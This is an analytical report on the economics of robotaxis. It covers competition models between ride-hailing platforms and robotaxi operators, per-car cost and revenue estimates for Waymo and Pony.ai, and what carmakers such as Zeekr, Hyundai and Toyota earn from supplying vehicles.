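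In an earlier draft by Siddiq and Taylor, the platform chooses its fleet first and sets fares and pay later. This order leads to the first result, that competing platforms can end up worse off with robotaxis than without them. Imagine two platforms that each sell rides at $20, pay drivers $15 and keep $5. Both buy robotaxis. By the time they set fares, they have already paid for the cars and an extra ride costs very little, so each is tempted to undercut the other. Say fares settle at $19. If the robotaxis cost $13 a ride over their lives, each platform keeps $6, which is more than before. If they cost $14.50, each keeps $4.50, and both would have been better off if neither had bought any. They may buy anyway, because a platform that held back would face a rival with lower costs.

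A platform pays for private cars only when it uses them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren’t Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits*, a rival can then easily call in cheap cars and start a price war, whereas expensive cars keep fares from falling so far. Siddiq told the magazine that partnerships between platforms, carmakers and self-driving start-ups are closer to platforms owning the cars, because the partners set the number of vehicles before they know demand.

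Owning the fleet is also a disadvantage in Noh, Tunca and Xu's *Evolution of Ride Services*, which models competition between a platform like Uber and an integrated robotaxi company like Waymo. In many of the larger markets they studied, the platform has more riders, more profit and shorter waits, and charges higher fares, even if it has higher costs. In Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), the researchers explain that the platform can bring out more drivers within hours by taking a smaller commission, while the robotaxi company has to buy more cars. When fares fall, the platform earns less, but the robotaxi company can make large losses on cars it has already paid for. Competition leaves both with much lower profits, and riders pay less but can wait longer.

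This result depends on the cost gap, and the researchers say that a robotaxi company with very large savings could still win. They argued in June 2026 that such savings had not arrived, since robotaxi rides usually cost more than ordinary ones. A platform can also cut fares only so far, because its drivers will stop working when pay gets too low. A robotaxi company that has already paid for its cars can keep operating as long as fares cover running costs, if its owner can accept the loss, as Alphabet can. The platform's advantage therefore seems more likely to help it avoid losses than keep its riders.

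Noh and his co-authors and Lian and van Ryzin seem to disagree about who does well when the two sides use separate apps because they model different opponents. Lian and van Ryzin's robotaxi supplier competes with a pool of drivers who come and go with their earnings. In *Evolution of Ride Services*, by Noh and his co-authors, it competes with a company that can respond by changing its commission. Uber looks more like that company than like the pool of drivers.

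*To Collaborate or Not* (2025) models whether a ride-hailing platform and a robotaxi company would share an app to avoid costly competition. The platform first decides whether to open its app to the robotaxi company and at what commission. The robotaxi company then decides whether to join, and both set fares. Joining makes riders trust the robotaxis more, but in the model the two companies never both prefer sharing unless one pays the other extra to agree. The deal between Uber and Waymo shows that companies do sometimes share, though its coming end fits the model a little better. The model probably understates the case for sharing because it leaves out the cost of the cars. An operator with expensive cars standing idle has a much stronger reason to join a busy app.

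### What is left for the owner of a private car

Tesla wants its customers to be able to add their own cars to its robotaxi network. Li and Zardini (2026), in *To Own or Not to Own?*, modelled a market of this kind, in which people decide whether to buy a self-driving car and whether to rent it out when they aren't using it. A single platform sets the fare and takes a commission. For each hour with a passenger, the owner is left with:

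(1 − commission) × fare − running cost × (1 + pickup time ÷ trip time)

Li and Zardini start with a fare of $18.75 an hour, a 25% commission and running costs of $6 an hour. If pickups took no time, the owner would receive $14.06 an hour after commission and keep $8.06 after running costs. A 20-minute ride at this fare costs $6.25, far less than robotaxi rides cost today, so the figures are more useful for understanding how the market works than for predicting income.

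In the model, a car costs $31.72 a day plus the cost of its driving system. In the dense city, where the driving system adds $30 a day, rented-out cars have passengers 73.4% of the time. A car available for the model's full 12-hour day would earn about $71, so its owner would make a profit of at most about $9 a day. In a city of medium density where the driving system adds nothing, rented-out cars have passengers only 23.5% of the time and earn at most $23 a day. That is less than the car's daily cost, so it would help pay for a car someone wanted anyway, but nobody would buy one just to rent it out.

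Li and Zardini then look for the combinations of fare and commission that earn the platform the most revenue. The owner's payment per passenger hour hardly changes among the best ones. When the driving system adds $10 a day to the cost of a car, the payment is about $12.70 an hour, a commission of about 32% at the starting fare. If the platform charged $25 an hour and still paid $12.70, its commission would be 49%. The platform pays owners just enough to keep nearly all their available cars in use, and the rest of the fare is split between the platform and its riders. Paying less would reduce its revenue, because owners would withdraw their cars and riders would go back to buying their own.

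Owners would presumably do better if they could choose between platforms, but the model has only one. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026) also has a single platform, which sets a different rental payment for each district and hour. Each owner lends out the car for any payment above a personal minimum. If those minimums are spread evenly between $2 and $12 an hour, a payment of $7 brings in half the available cars, and the owners who accept gain $2.50 an hour on average. This calculation leaves out the price of the car because the owners already have one. They may be in the weakest position in any of the models, since the platform knows that their cars earn nothing when parked.

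### What carmakers can take from the models

None of these models has a carmaker as a separate player.

| Model | Who provides the robotaxis | Where the price of the car comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Freund and colleagues | A robotaxi supplier | Part of the supplier's costs |
| Lian and van Ryzin | One supplier or several | Part of the suppliers' costs |
| Siddiq and Taylor | Platforms or private owners | A given cost |
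| Noh and colleagues | An integrated robotaxi company | Part of the company's costs |
| *To Collaborate or Not* | A robotaxi company | Nowhere |
| Li and Zardini | Private owners | A given daily cost |
| Wang and colleagues | Private owners and the platform | Nowhere |

The "supplier" in the first two models therefore provides a finished robotaxi, with the driving system already working, and does not represent a company like Jaguar or Lucid. Its profit would have to cover both the carmaker and the developer of the driving system. Tesla fits this description, as GM did while it owned most of Cruise. For everyone else, the models give at best the supplier's total profit, not how the two companies would split it. The bargaining formula could give the split, but only with a separate estimate of how easily each company could be replaced. Siddiq and Taylor noted a similar gap in their earlier draft,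 writing that independent fleet owners with market power would need a different model.

The results on fleet size carry over much better. A carmaker that earns an ordinary margin on each car cares mostly about how many it sells, and peaks in demand hold that number down. In the city with a rush hour, an operator would buy closer to 1,000 robotaxis than 3,000. Private car ownership could fall or rise. In one of Li and Zardini's medium-density examples, renting reduces the share of people who own a car from 34.4% to 22.9%, although shared cars would also wear out faster. But when the platform chooses the terms that earn it the most, ownership stays close to its level without sharing if cars are cheap, and rises if they are expensive. A carmaker might find such a platform a better partner than one that tried to keep fares low.

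The models also suggest a limit on what a carmaker with a scarce car can charge. In the bargaining example, the loss of the rival car raised the price from $49,500 to $98,000. Spread over five years, that increase adds almost $27 a day to the cost of each robotaxi, so the car in the rush-hour example would need more than 18 rides a day to break even instead of 15. The carmaker would earn more on each car but sell fewer, because the operator would stop buying sooner. The bargaining example leaves out this drop in sales because it covers only one car.

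The warning about idle cars applies to any carmaker that wants to be paid by the mile. If it leases its cars for a share of the fares instead of selling them, it is in the same position as the supplier on the open platform, and its earnings depend on someone else's dispatch software. It would need a guaranteed minimum number of rides or miles before it built the cars.

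## What company accounts, costs and forecasts show

A carmaker considering such a lease would want to know how busy robotaxis are and what they cost to run, but the companies disclose only part of this. Waymo publishes its number of rides but not its costs. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer listed in New York and Hong Kong, has published its daily revenue per car in two cities.

### Waymo inside Alphabet's accounts

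Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Waymo. It includes Waymo's results in a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet can afford this, since the group still made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the quarter.

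Waymo accounts for an unknown share of the Other Bets loss. Alphabet describes Other Bets as several businesses combined, with revenue mainly from self-driving rides and internet services. The segment has also included ventures with little to sell yet, such as Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, and Wing, which delivers goods by drone. Their research costs are part of the same total.

Waymo's revenue is almost as hard to work out. Using data from California's utilities regulator, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 4.08 million rides in the state in the third quarter, 53% or about 1.4 million more than a year earlier. At $20 a ride, the extra rides would have added $28 million in revenue. Revenue for the whole division grew by about the same amount, or 8%. But Waymo also expanded in other states over that year, so either it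 collects less than $20 a ride on average or another business in the division shrank, and the accounts do not show which.

The accounts also don't show whether Waymo makes money on a ride. If it spends more on each trip than the passenger pays, growth makes the loss bigger. If the rides are profitable and the loss comes from research and opening new cities, growth would eventually eliminate it. Judging which is more likely requires an estimate of what a single car earns and costs.

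### How busy the cars are

Each of Waymo's 4,000 or so cars gave about 125 rides a week in November, or 18 a day, down from 19 a day in February, when the fleet was smaller.

The average hides a large difference between places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city at the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and 300 or fewer in most other places. California had about 357,000 rides a week that month, or 24 per car per day with 2,100 cars. The other 1,900 or so cars shared roughly 143,000 rides a week, or about 11 per car per day. These figures mix September and November data, and the California fleet was probably somewhat larger than 2,100, so the true gap is probably smaller. With 2,400 cars in California, the gap would still be wide, at 21 rides per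 car per day there and 13 elsewhere.

Waymo has only just started in many of the other cities, and new services are usually quiet at first, so they could catch up. The Californian data suggest, though, that adding cars does not automatically bring riders. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. According to Hubbard, the cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard's possible reasons include a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars moving into position for new areas, and a slow return to freeways, which Waymo had stopped using for more than two months. September was a record month, so demand had not disappeared.

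The average passenger trip was 4.25 miles. Including empty driving, Waymo drove about 8.2 miles per ride sold, compared with 6.7 in the second quarter. At 18 rides a day, a car would drive about 148 miles a day, or 54,000 a year. That is close to the fleet average of about 50,000 miles a year per car, based on 4,000 cars and the 50 million driverless miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

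### An account for one car

The table below estimates what one Waymo car earns and costs per day and over its lifetime. The figures for rides, miles and remote staff time come from published data. Waymo does not publish its average fare or its costs, so the other inputs are assumptions, as is the five-year life. The $20 fare and the $50,000 car are the same illustrative figures as before.

| Item | Basis | Per day | Over five years |
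|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | 18 rides (published) at $20 (assumed) | $360 | $657,000 |
| Charging, tyres and servicing | 8.2 miles a ride (published, California) at 20 cents a mile (assumed) | $30 | $54,000 |
| Remote help | 1.8 minutes a ride (published) at $30 an hour (assumed) | $16 | $30,000 |
| Payment fees and customer support | $1.50 a ride (assumed) | $27 | $49,000 |
| Depots and street crews | Assumed | $90 | $164,000 |
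| Insurance | Assumed | $35 | $64,000 |
| Driving-system hardware, installed | $40,000 (assumed) | $22 | $40,000 |
| Base vehicle | $50,000 (assumed) | $27 | $50,000 |
| Left for research, mapping, head office and profit | | $113 | $206,000 |

On these figures, the car's price is less than 8% of the fares it brings in. If the carmaker earned an 8% margin, it would make $4,000 on the car, and the operator would have about fifty times as much left over. But the operator would still have to pay for its engineers, whereas the carmaker's work would be finished. With 4,000 such cars, Waymo would have about $42 million left each quarter, or 2% of the Other Bets loss.

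Remote help is a small cost and could become smaller. The Californian data record 161,824 occasions in the quarter when remote staff helped a stopped car, about one for every 25 rides. If Waymo's cars stopped as often everywhere as they did in California, it had enough remote staff on duty in February to spend about 44 minutes on each stop. Staff must therefore spend much of their time either waiting or handling requests from cars that keep moving. If they are mostly waiting, Waymo could add many cars before it needed more staff. Hubbard points out that the number of stops rises with miles rather than rides, so empty cars need help too.

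The insurance figure may be too high. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the quarter, or one for every 166,000 miles, and the regulator counts any contact, however minor. At that rate a car would have one or two collisions in its lifetime. Insurers may still want a high premium, because a rare serious crash could bring a very large claim against a company as rich as Alphabet.

### What moves the result most

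The next table makes each input 25% worse in turn and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Change | Left per day |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | $113 |
| Fare | $20 to $15 | $23 |
| Rides per day | 18 to 13.5 | $41 |
| Depots and street crews | $90 to $112.50 a day | $90 |
| Life of the car | 5 years to 3.75 | $97 |
| Insurance | $35 to $43.75 a day | $104 |
| Base vehicle | $50,000 to $62,500 | $106 |
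| Charging, tyres and servicing | 20 to 25 cents a mile | $106 |
| Driving-system hardware | $40,000 to $50,000 | $107 |
| Remote help | $30 to $37.50 an hour | $109 |

The fare, which Waymo does not disclose, matters most, followed by the number of rides. Under these assumptions, a car in a busy Californian fleet with 24 rides a day would have $209 left each day, while a car elsewhere with 11 rides a day would have about $1 left. Waymo could therefore be making good money on its cars in San Francisco and almost nothing in its newer cities, although fares and depot costs also differ from city to city.

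The price of the car matters little to the operator. If it doubled to $100,000, the operator could make up the difference with two more rides per car each day. A carmaker with a scarce car could therefore charge a busy operator far more than an ordinary price before the operator quit the business. Competition between carmakers, rather than the operator's budget, keeps the price of ordinary cars down.

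A longer-lived car saves the operator a little money. At 54,000 miles a year, a car would pass 160,000 miles after three years and reach 270,000 after five. Having to scrap it after three years instead of five would cost the operator $33 a day, about as much as giving two fewer rides a day.

### The forecast of $1 a mile

Iyer and Alton's 2019 forecast of driverless rides for less than $1 a mile has not come true in the United States. At an assumed fare of $20, an average Californian trip would cost $4.70 a mile. Robotaxi rides usually cost more than ordinary ones, as the Maryland researchers noted.

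The account for one car helps to explain why. At $1 a mile, the average trip would bring in $4.25. Charging, servicing, remote help, payment and support cost $4.04 a ride, which leaves 21 cents towards the depot, the insurance and the car. At 18 rides a day, the car needs a fare of about $13.70, or $3.20 a mile, to break even. At 40 rides a day, it would need $8.40, or about $2 a mile. Removing the driver saves a lot, but the operator still has to clean, park and insure the car and run it empty to the next passenger, most of which an Uber driver does without a separate charge.

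The forecast could still come true if costs fall a long way, but lower costs may raise operators' profits instead of cutting fares. A company with few driverless competitors has no reason to charge $5 while passengers will pay $20, even if its costs would allow it. Rides would then become cheap only once driving systems compete with each other.

### Pony.ai's break-even cars

Pony.ai charges much lower fares. In November 2025 it announced that its newest cars had reached break-even across the southern Chinese city of Guangzhou, meaning that fares covered the costs of the cars themselves. Its finance chief, Leo Wang, said in Pony.ai's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that over two weeks each car took in 299 yuan a day after discounts and refunds, from an average of 23 rides. That is $45 a day and 13 yuan, or less than $2, a ride at the exchange rate in Pony.ai's latest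 accounts, about 6.70 yuan to the dollar.

Pony.ai's costs came to no more than $45 a day per car, including charging, remote help, ground staff, servicing, insurance, parking, network fees and the car's loss of value over six years. That is half the assumed cost of depots and street crews alone in the Waymo account. Low Chinese wages must explain part of the difference. Pony.ai also says it cut the cost of the parts in its driving system by 70% from the previous generation, and by a further 20% for cars built in 2026, to about a quarter of the earlier cost. With costs as low as Pony.ai's, a ride at $1 a mile would make a good profit in California.

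Pony.ai's Gen-7 robotaxis broke even in the neighbouring city of Shenzhen in February 2026, when each car averaged 338 yuan in revenue and again 23 rides a day, according to *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*. Cars averaged 26 paid rides a day during that month's Chinese New Year holiday, so they must have averaged fewer than 23 on other days. Pony.ai's whole Chinese fleet averaged 15 rides a day for most of 2025. At the Guangzhou fare, 15 rides would bring in 195 yuan, about a third less than the cars needed to break even there.

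Pony.ai chose which cities, cars and weeks to report, and it has not published the amount of each cost, so readers cannot check, for example, how much the result depends on the cars lasting six years. Still, it has disclosed more about the economics of a single car than Waymo has. Its low fares also make break-even harder to reach.

The cost of the cars is a small part of what Pony.ai spends. Its stock exchange filing for the third quarter of 2026, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports revenue of $44.6 million and a gross profit, meaning revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold, of $7.9 million. Operating expenses were $76.6 million, of which $60.1 million was for research. The operating loss was $68.7 million, slightly less than the $69.7 million loss a year earlier.

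If a car in Shenzhen costs no more to run than one in Guangzhou, the extra 39 yuan ($5.80) a day is profit, or about $535 a quarter. Pony.ai's 2,768 cars would then earn about $1.5 million a quarter in total, and the company would need more than 140,000 cars to cover its operating expenses. At a profit of 100 yuan per car per day, it would need about 56,000. Both fleet estimates are somewhat too high because Pony.ai's truck business shares the research and should pay for part of it, but the company would still need many times its current fleet. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, makes the similar point that the break-even figure leaves out central research, the slow start in each new city and the expansion abroad.

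### Selling cars as well as rides

Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue grew by 165% to $17.8 million in the third quarter. The total includes both passenger fares and money from partners who buy finished robotaxis, and the company does not report the two separately. If every car in its fleet had earned the Shenzhen figure on every day of the quarter, fares would have come to about $12.8 million, leaving at least $5 million from other sources. The remainder was probably larger, because the fleet was smaller for most of the quarter.

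In a joint fleet, Pony.ai supplies the car with its driving system, a ride-hailing platform finds the passengers, and a local company looks after the vehicles. Pony.ai earns a share of the revenue or a licence fee for as long as the car runs, according to 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). Wang told the outlet that this recurring income has a higher margin. Partners also pay for much of the cost of the cars. As in Uber's plan with Lucid and Nuro, several companies share the fare, but here the owner of the driving system also sells the car.

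A partner that buys the car, pays for its upkeep and gives Pony.ai part of the fares will lose money unless the car earns clearly more than it costs to run and buy. Partners may expect costs to keep falling, or they may be working in places with higher fares. Pony.ai says it is concentrating on such places abroad, including London and Manchester. A partner's second order would be better evidence that it makes money than its first, which shows only that it hopes to. 虎嗅网 treats repeat orders as one of the main tests for Pony.ai, since weak ones would also reduce its licence fees and revenue shares.

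WeRide's revenue rose by 88% to 322 million yuan (about $48 million) in the third quarter. Nearly half came from abroad, where its margins are higher, but the company is still losing money, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, covered 30 cities by October. Like Waymo, it belongs to a much larger group, so Baidu's overall profit is little evidence of whether Apollo Go makes money.

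### What investors and lenders believe

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from Alphabet and outside investors at a valuation of $126 billion. In October it borrowed money for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan from lenders including the investment firms PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. Neither figure measures profit. The valuation reflects the price some investors agreed to pay for a small part of the company, and they gain if others later value it more highly.

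If Waymo is one day worth 20 times its yearly profit, a fairly ordinary ratio for a large and successful company, a value of $126 billion requires a profit of $6.3 billion a year. In the account above, each car earns about $41,000 a year after its own costs, so Waymo would need about 150,000 cars, nearly 40 times its present fleet, before it paid for any research. If competition brought the fare down to $15, each car would earn about $8,400 and Waymo would need 750,000 cars. Investors must therefore expect a much larger fleet, much lower costs, or other income such as licences for the driving system.

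Waymo's investors have probably seen accounts that the company does not show to the public, so their judgement deserves some weight. But Pony.ai's investors had detailed accounts too, and its shares fell from $14.50 at the end of 2025 to $3.70 on November 18, 2026, according to 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). Its robotaxi revenue more than doubled over the year. Neither share price shows whether Pony.ai is a good business, but the drop shows how much beliefs about the same company can change within a year. Waymo has no daily share price, so its $126 billion valuation has not been tested in the same way.

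The lenders receive interest and their money back, but nothing extra if Waymo comes to dominate the market. Their loan suggests that they expect Waymo to survive and pay its debts, perhaps partly because Alphabet backs the company.

Waymo intends to use some of the loan to expand to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) adds that the plan includes 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. Bloomberg still counted about 4,000 in November, which left Waymo weeks to double its fleet. The 2027 target may be more realistic, but at 125 rides per car per week, Waymo would need to sell 2.5 million rides a week, five times as many as now.

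Waymo might have to cut fares to find more passengers. In the account above, 4,000 cars at a $20 fare leave about $165 million a year. With 20,000 cars and a $15 fare, Waymo would have about $168 million, almost the same amount for carrying five times as many passengers. Its carmakers would have sold 16,000 more cars, worth $800 million at $50,000 each. Growth that relies on cheaper rides could therefore be much better for carmakers and passengers than for the operator, at least until costs fall.

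Forecasts of fleet size have so far been more reliable than forecasts of cheap fares. In November 2025 Pony.ai expected to have more than 3,000 cars during 2026. It had 2,768 by the end of September 2026 and has raised its year-end target to 3,500. A company that can raise the money has much more control over how many cars it buys than over what passengers will pay.

### Who earns money now

Carmakers and other suppliers get paid first, whether or not the service as a whole makes money. Hyundai says building robotaxis is already profitable. Depot companies and insurers probably make only small profits on this work, because there are few robotaxis and many of these firms have plenty of competitors.

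Carmakers can also be paid before any cars are built. In the third quarter of 2025 Pony.ai spent $12.7 million on one-time fees to customise its newest vehicles, presumably mostly to the companies that engineered them. As in Coase's examples, the customer, here Pony.ai, paid for the specialised work. This protects a carmaker from hold-up but gives the customer a stronger claim to what it has paid for.

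Pony.ai also has a reason to share its orders among several carmakers. It developed its three newest models with Toyota and two Chinese carmakers, BAIC and GAC. Asked on the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* whether it would be cheaper to work with only one, its chief executive, James Peng, answered that local governments and residents strongly prefer taxis from local brands once a fleet becomes large. Peng also said that fitting the driving system into different cars is technically very hard, so Pony.ai must think the local connection is worth the effort. This preference gives a carmaker bargaining power in its home market that a foreign rival cannot easily match, but it does not help in a city that has no carmaker of its own.

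The companies that own driving systems are expected to earn the most later, but none of the accounts yet shows them doing so. Pony.ai's cars cover their own costs in two cities, but the company spends far more on research than those cars can earn. Waymo may do better per car, especially in California, where it is busiest and American fares are much higher, but its published figures are not enough to confirm this. WeRide is growing but still losing money. The partners who buy Pony.ai's cars are in the least certain position, since they pay for both the vehicles and the driving system. Pony.ai's plans with partners abroad cover more than 4,000 cars, but were still under negotiation in November 2026.

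## What carmakers get from selling vehicles to robotaxi companies

Pony.ai's partners buy a car with the driving system already working, while Waymo's suppliers mostly sell it only the base vehicle. In about ten years, Waymo has made deals with Chrysler, Jaguar, Zeekr, Hyundai and Toyota. The companies keep their contracts private, but announcements, import records and analysts' estimates give a rough idea of how many cars each carmaker has sold and for how much.

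### Chrysler and Jaguar

In May 2018 Chrysler's parent company, Fiat Chrysler, announced that it would supply Waymo with up to 62,000 Pacifica Hybrid minivans. At their list price of about $40,000, the full number would have brought in nearly $2.5 billion. Waymo put only several hundred on the road and retired the last of them in 2023. The companies also discussed offering Waymo's driving system in private cars, and in 2020 Fiat Chrysler chose Waymo as its exclusive partner for fully driverless technology. The exclusivity bound only Fiat Chrysler, so Waymo could still buy cars from other companies. The partnership did not produce a private car with Waymo's system.

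Jaguar's agreement, also from 2018, was for up to 20,000 electric I-PACE cars in the first two years of production. In May 2025 Waymo had about 1,500 cars in service, had received its last delivery from Jaguar, and planned to fit out just over 2,000 more. The total of roughly 3,500 cars is less than a fifth of the announced number. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* puts the price of the base car at about $75,000. At that price, Jaguar would have taken in about $260 million, compared with $1.5 billion for 20,000 cars.

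The words "up to" in both deals seem to have capped Waymo's purchases without obliging it to buy many cars. Chrysler and Jaguar could accept this because they were already making these cars for private buyers and had not built a factory for Waymo. The arrangement was also risky for Waymo. Jaguar stopped making the I-PACE, which Electrek's *Hyundai is reportedly looking to supply Waymo with 50,000 IONIQ 5* calls a dead-end platform. Waymo had bought too few to keep the model in production, so it had to stock up and find another supplier.

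Magna earned money twice from Waymo's deal with Jaguar. It assembled the I-PACE for Jaguar under contract in Austria, then helped Waymo install the driving system in Mesa. Magna, unlike Jaguar, still has work now that Waymo has moved on to other base vehicles.

### Zeekr and the Ojai

Waymo and Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely, announced their partnership in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Their vehicle, the Ojai, is a four-seat electric robotaxi van with sliding doors and no pillar between them. It carried its first public riders in May 2026. Molla writes in *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla* that Zeekr makes it exclusively for Waymo.

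Waymo had imported more than 3,200 of the Zeekr vans by August 2026, including over 2,600 that year, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026). The research firm MoffettNathanson, which tracks shipping data, expected the total to reach 5,000 by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026). Waymo's fleet grew by only about 1,000 cars between February and November, so many of the vans must have replaced older Jaguars or still been waiting for their hardware.

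It is hard to say what Zeekr earns on each van. Most reports put the base vehicle at about $38,000, but Molla gives that as the retail price of a similar vehicle, and Waymo may pay a different price. Reports also differ on the tariff. At CleanTechnica's rate of 102.5%, a $38,500 van costs Waymo about $78,000. At the 127.5% rate in Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a $38,000 van would cost about $86,000.

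The Next Web, however, reports that Waymo imports stripped-down bodies and pays the tariff on a value of $10,000 to $20,000 each. American customs normally charges duty on the price the importer paid, so Zeekr would have to sell the bodies for far less than $38,000. That seems low for a van with a 93 kWh battery. The $78,000 estimate is more plausible, though neither company has confirmed it.

If that is right, the US government collects more on each van than Zeekr does, and nearly $200 million on 5,000 vans. Waymo can afford this, because a $78,000 van costs about $15 a day more over five years than the $50,000 car in the earlier account of a Waymo robotaxi. One extra ride a day would cover the difference.

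Morgan Stanley estimates that a finished Ojai costs about $125,000, compared with roughly $200,000 for the Jaguar. Subtracting $78,000 for the van and its tariff from the Ojai's cost leaves $47,000 for the driving system's hardware and installation. Axios and CleanTechnica put the hardware at $20,000 to $25,000, and CleanTechnica's figure explicitly excludes installation. Nothing public suggests that Zeekr gets a share of the fares.

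### Hyundai

In October 2024 Waymo (2024) announced that it would add its self-driving system to the Ioniq 5, an electric SUV that Hyundai builds in Georgia. Hyundai delivers the car with power doors and redundant steering and braking. Hyundai had recently started what it calls a foundry business, a term for chip factories that make products for other companies. The business offers any developer vehicles that are ready for a self-driving system, and Waymo was its first customer.

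Hyundai's regular deliveries to Waymo took two years to start. On October 1, 2026, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said they had begun that quarter (iNews24, 2026). In September, he had told an event in San Jose that Hyundai would build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5s for Waymo, according to *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* (Popa, 2026). He added that the robotaxi manufacturing business was already profitable and was becoming a separate unit.

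Hyundai is the only one of the five carmakers to have said publicly that supplying robotaxi companies makes money. At the time, it had not yet begun regular deliveries to Waymo, so the profit must have come from something else. It may have come from the Ioniq 5s Hyundai builds for Motional, its own self-driving company, or from engineering work or test cars that Waymo paid for. Hyundai has not published the size of the profit or explained how much of the factory's cost it counts. The statement is good evidence that Hyundai is not subsidising the cars heavily to win the order, but weak evidence of what it will earn on tens of thousands of them.

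In February 2026, Gasgoo's *Behind a Potential $2.5B Deal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Hyundai wanted to supply 50,000 cars by 2028 at an estimated $50,000 each. Neither company has confirmed these figures. Muñoz's "tens of thousands" is compatible with 50,000, but also with 20,000, and he gave no price. According to the same report, Hyundai expected a company-wide operating margin of 6.3% to 7.3% in 2026. At that margin, it would earn about $3,150 to $3,650 on a $50,000 car, and at most about $180 million on the whole order. In the account for one car, Waymo had $206,000 left over for research and profit.

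Hyundai builds the car and ships it to Magna. Hyundai's head of self-driving says in CleanTechnica's *Hyundai Partners With Waymo To Produce An IONIQ 5 Robotaxi*, whose author travelled at Hyundai's expense, that Hyundai does about 90% of the build and Magna 10%. Those figures cannot be shares of the cost, because if the car costs $50,000 and the hardware and its installation cost $47,000, as they appear to for the Ojai, Hyundai's part is slightly more than half.

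Hyundai is also eager to learn more about Waymo's hardware and software, CleanTechnica found, and Gasgoo suggests that it could collect data to improve its own driving technology. But Waymo has little reason to give Hyundai such data, because Hyundai owns Motional, which now runs its own driverless cars on Uber in Las Vegas (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). Hyundai gave no specifics when CleanTechnica asked whether it would ever sell private cars with Waymo's system.

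### Toyota

Toyota will do more of the work of building robotaxis than any earlier supplier. Toyota (2026) announced on October 30 that it would build its bZ4X electric SUV for Waymo and install the driving system's hardware at the same plant in Toyota City. Tests of the fleet will begin in Japan in 2027, and the United Kingdom and other markets will follow in later years. It remains to be seen whether the car will reach American cities (Pappas, 2026, *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ*). Toyota announced no volume or price.

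By doing the installation itself, Toyota earns the money that Magna would otherwise get, perhaps a few thousand dollars a car. This also makes Toyota and Waymo more dependent on each other. In Mesa, Waymo can switch to another base vehicle and keep the same plant and contractor. In Japan, if it fell out with Toyota, it would lose both the carmaker and the installation line. Toyota would be left with equipment that only Waymo can use, unless Waymo paid for it, as the customers in Coase's examples often did.

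Toyota could also get self-driving technology from Waymo for the cars it sells to private buyers, which no carmaker has done yet. The two companies have been discussing this since April 2025, but it is only a possibility for now, and Chrysler's similar talks led nowhere. Toyota is keeping other options open by also building a robotaxi with Pony.ai.

| | Announced volume | Base vehicles so far | Estimated price | Who installs the hardware | Exclusivity | Beyond the car |
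|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler | Up to 62,000 | Several hundred | About $40,000 (list price) | Waymo and contractors | From 2020, on the carmaker's side | Talks on private cars |
| Jaguar | Up to 20,000 | About 3,500 | $75,000 | Waymo with Magna | None known | None known |
| Zeekr | None known | More than 3,200 by August 2026 | $38,000 before tariff | Waymo with Magna | Van made only for Waymo | None known |
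| Hyundai | "Tens of thousands" | Deliveries began in late 2026 | $50,000 (unconfirmed) | Waymo with Magna | None; Motional uses the same model | Possible learning |
| Toyota | None given | None | None given | Toyota | None known | Installation work; talks on private cars |

### Tariffs and a ban on Chinese vehicles

Tariffs give an American factory a large advantage over a Chinese one. They slightly more than double the price Waymo pays for a Zeekr van, so if Waymo could get an equally useful Hyundai Ioniq 5 for $50,000, Zeekr would have to sell the van for less than $25,000 to match it. Waymo was already in talks with Hyundai in September 2024, when Kothari (2024), in *Waymo And Hyundai May Team Up For Next-Gen Robotaxis*, suggested that tariffs might be affecting Waymo's plans for the Zeekr van.

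The bargaining formula gives a rough idea of what this is worth to Hyundai. The table below uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which a robotaxi brings its operator $150,000 before the cost of the car, and the car costs $45,000 to build and would earn its maker $1,000 elsewhere. It assumes the alternatives are equally good and varies only their cost.

| Waymo's best alternative to the Georgia-built car | Cost of the alternative | Equal-split price of the Georgia-built car | Carmaker's profit |
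|---|---|---|---|
| A rival car, as in Case 1 | $53,000 | $49,500 | $4,500 |
| A more expensive rival car | $60,000 | $53,000 | $8,000 |
| The Ojai, including tariff | $78,000 | $62,000 | $17,000 |
| No suitable car | None | $98,000 | $53,000 |

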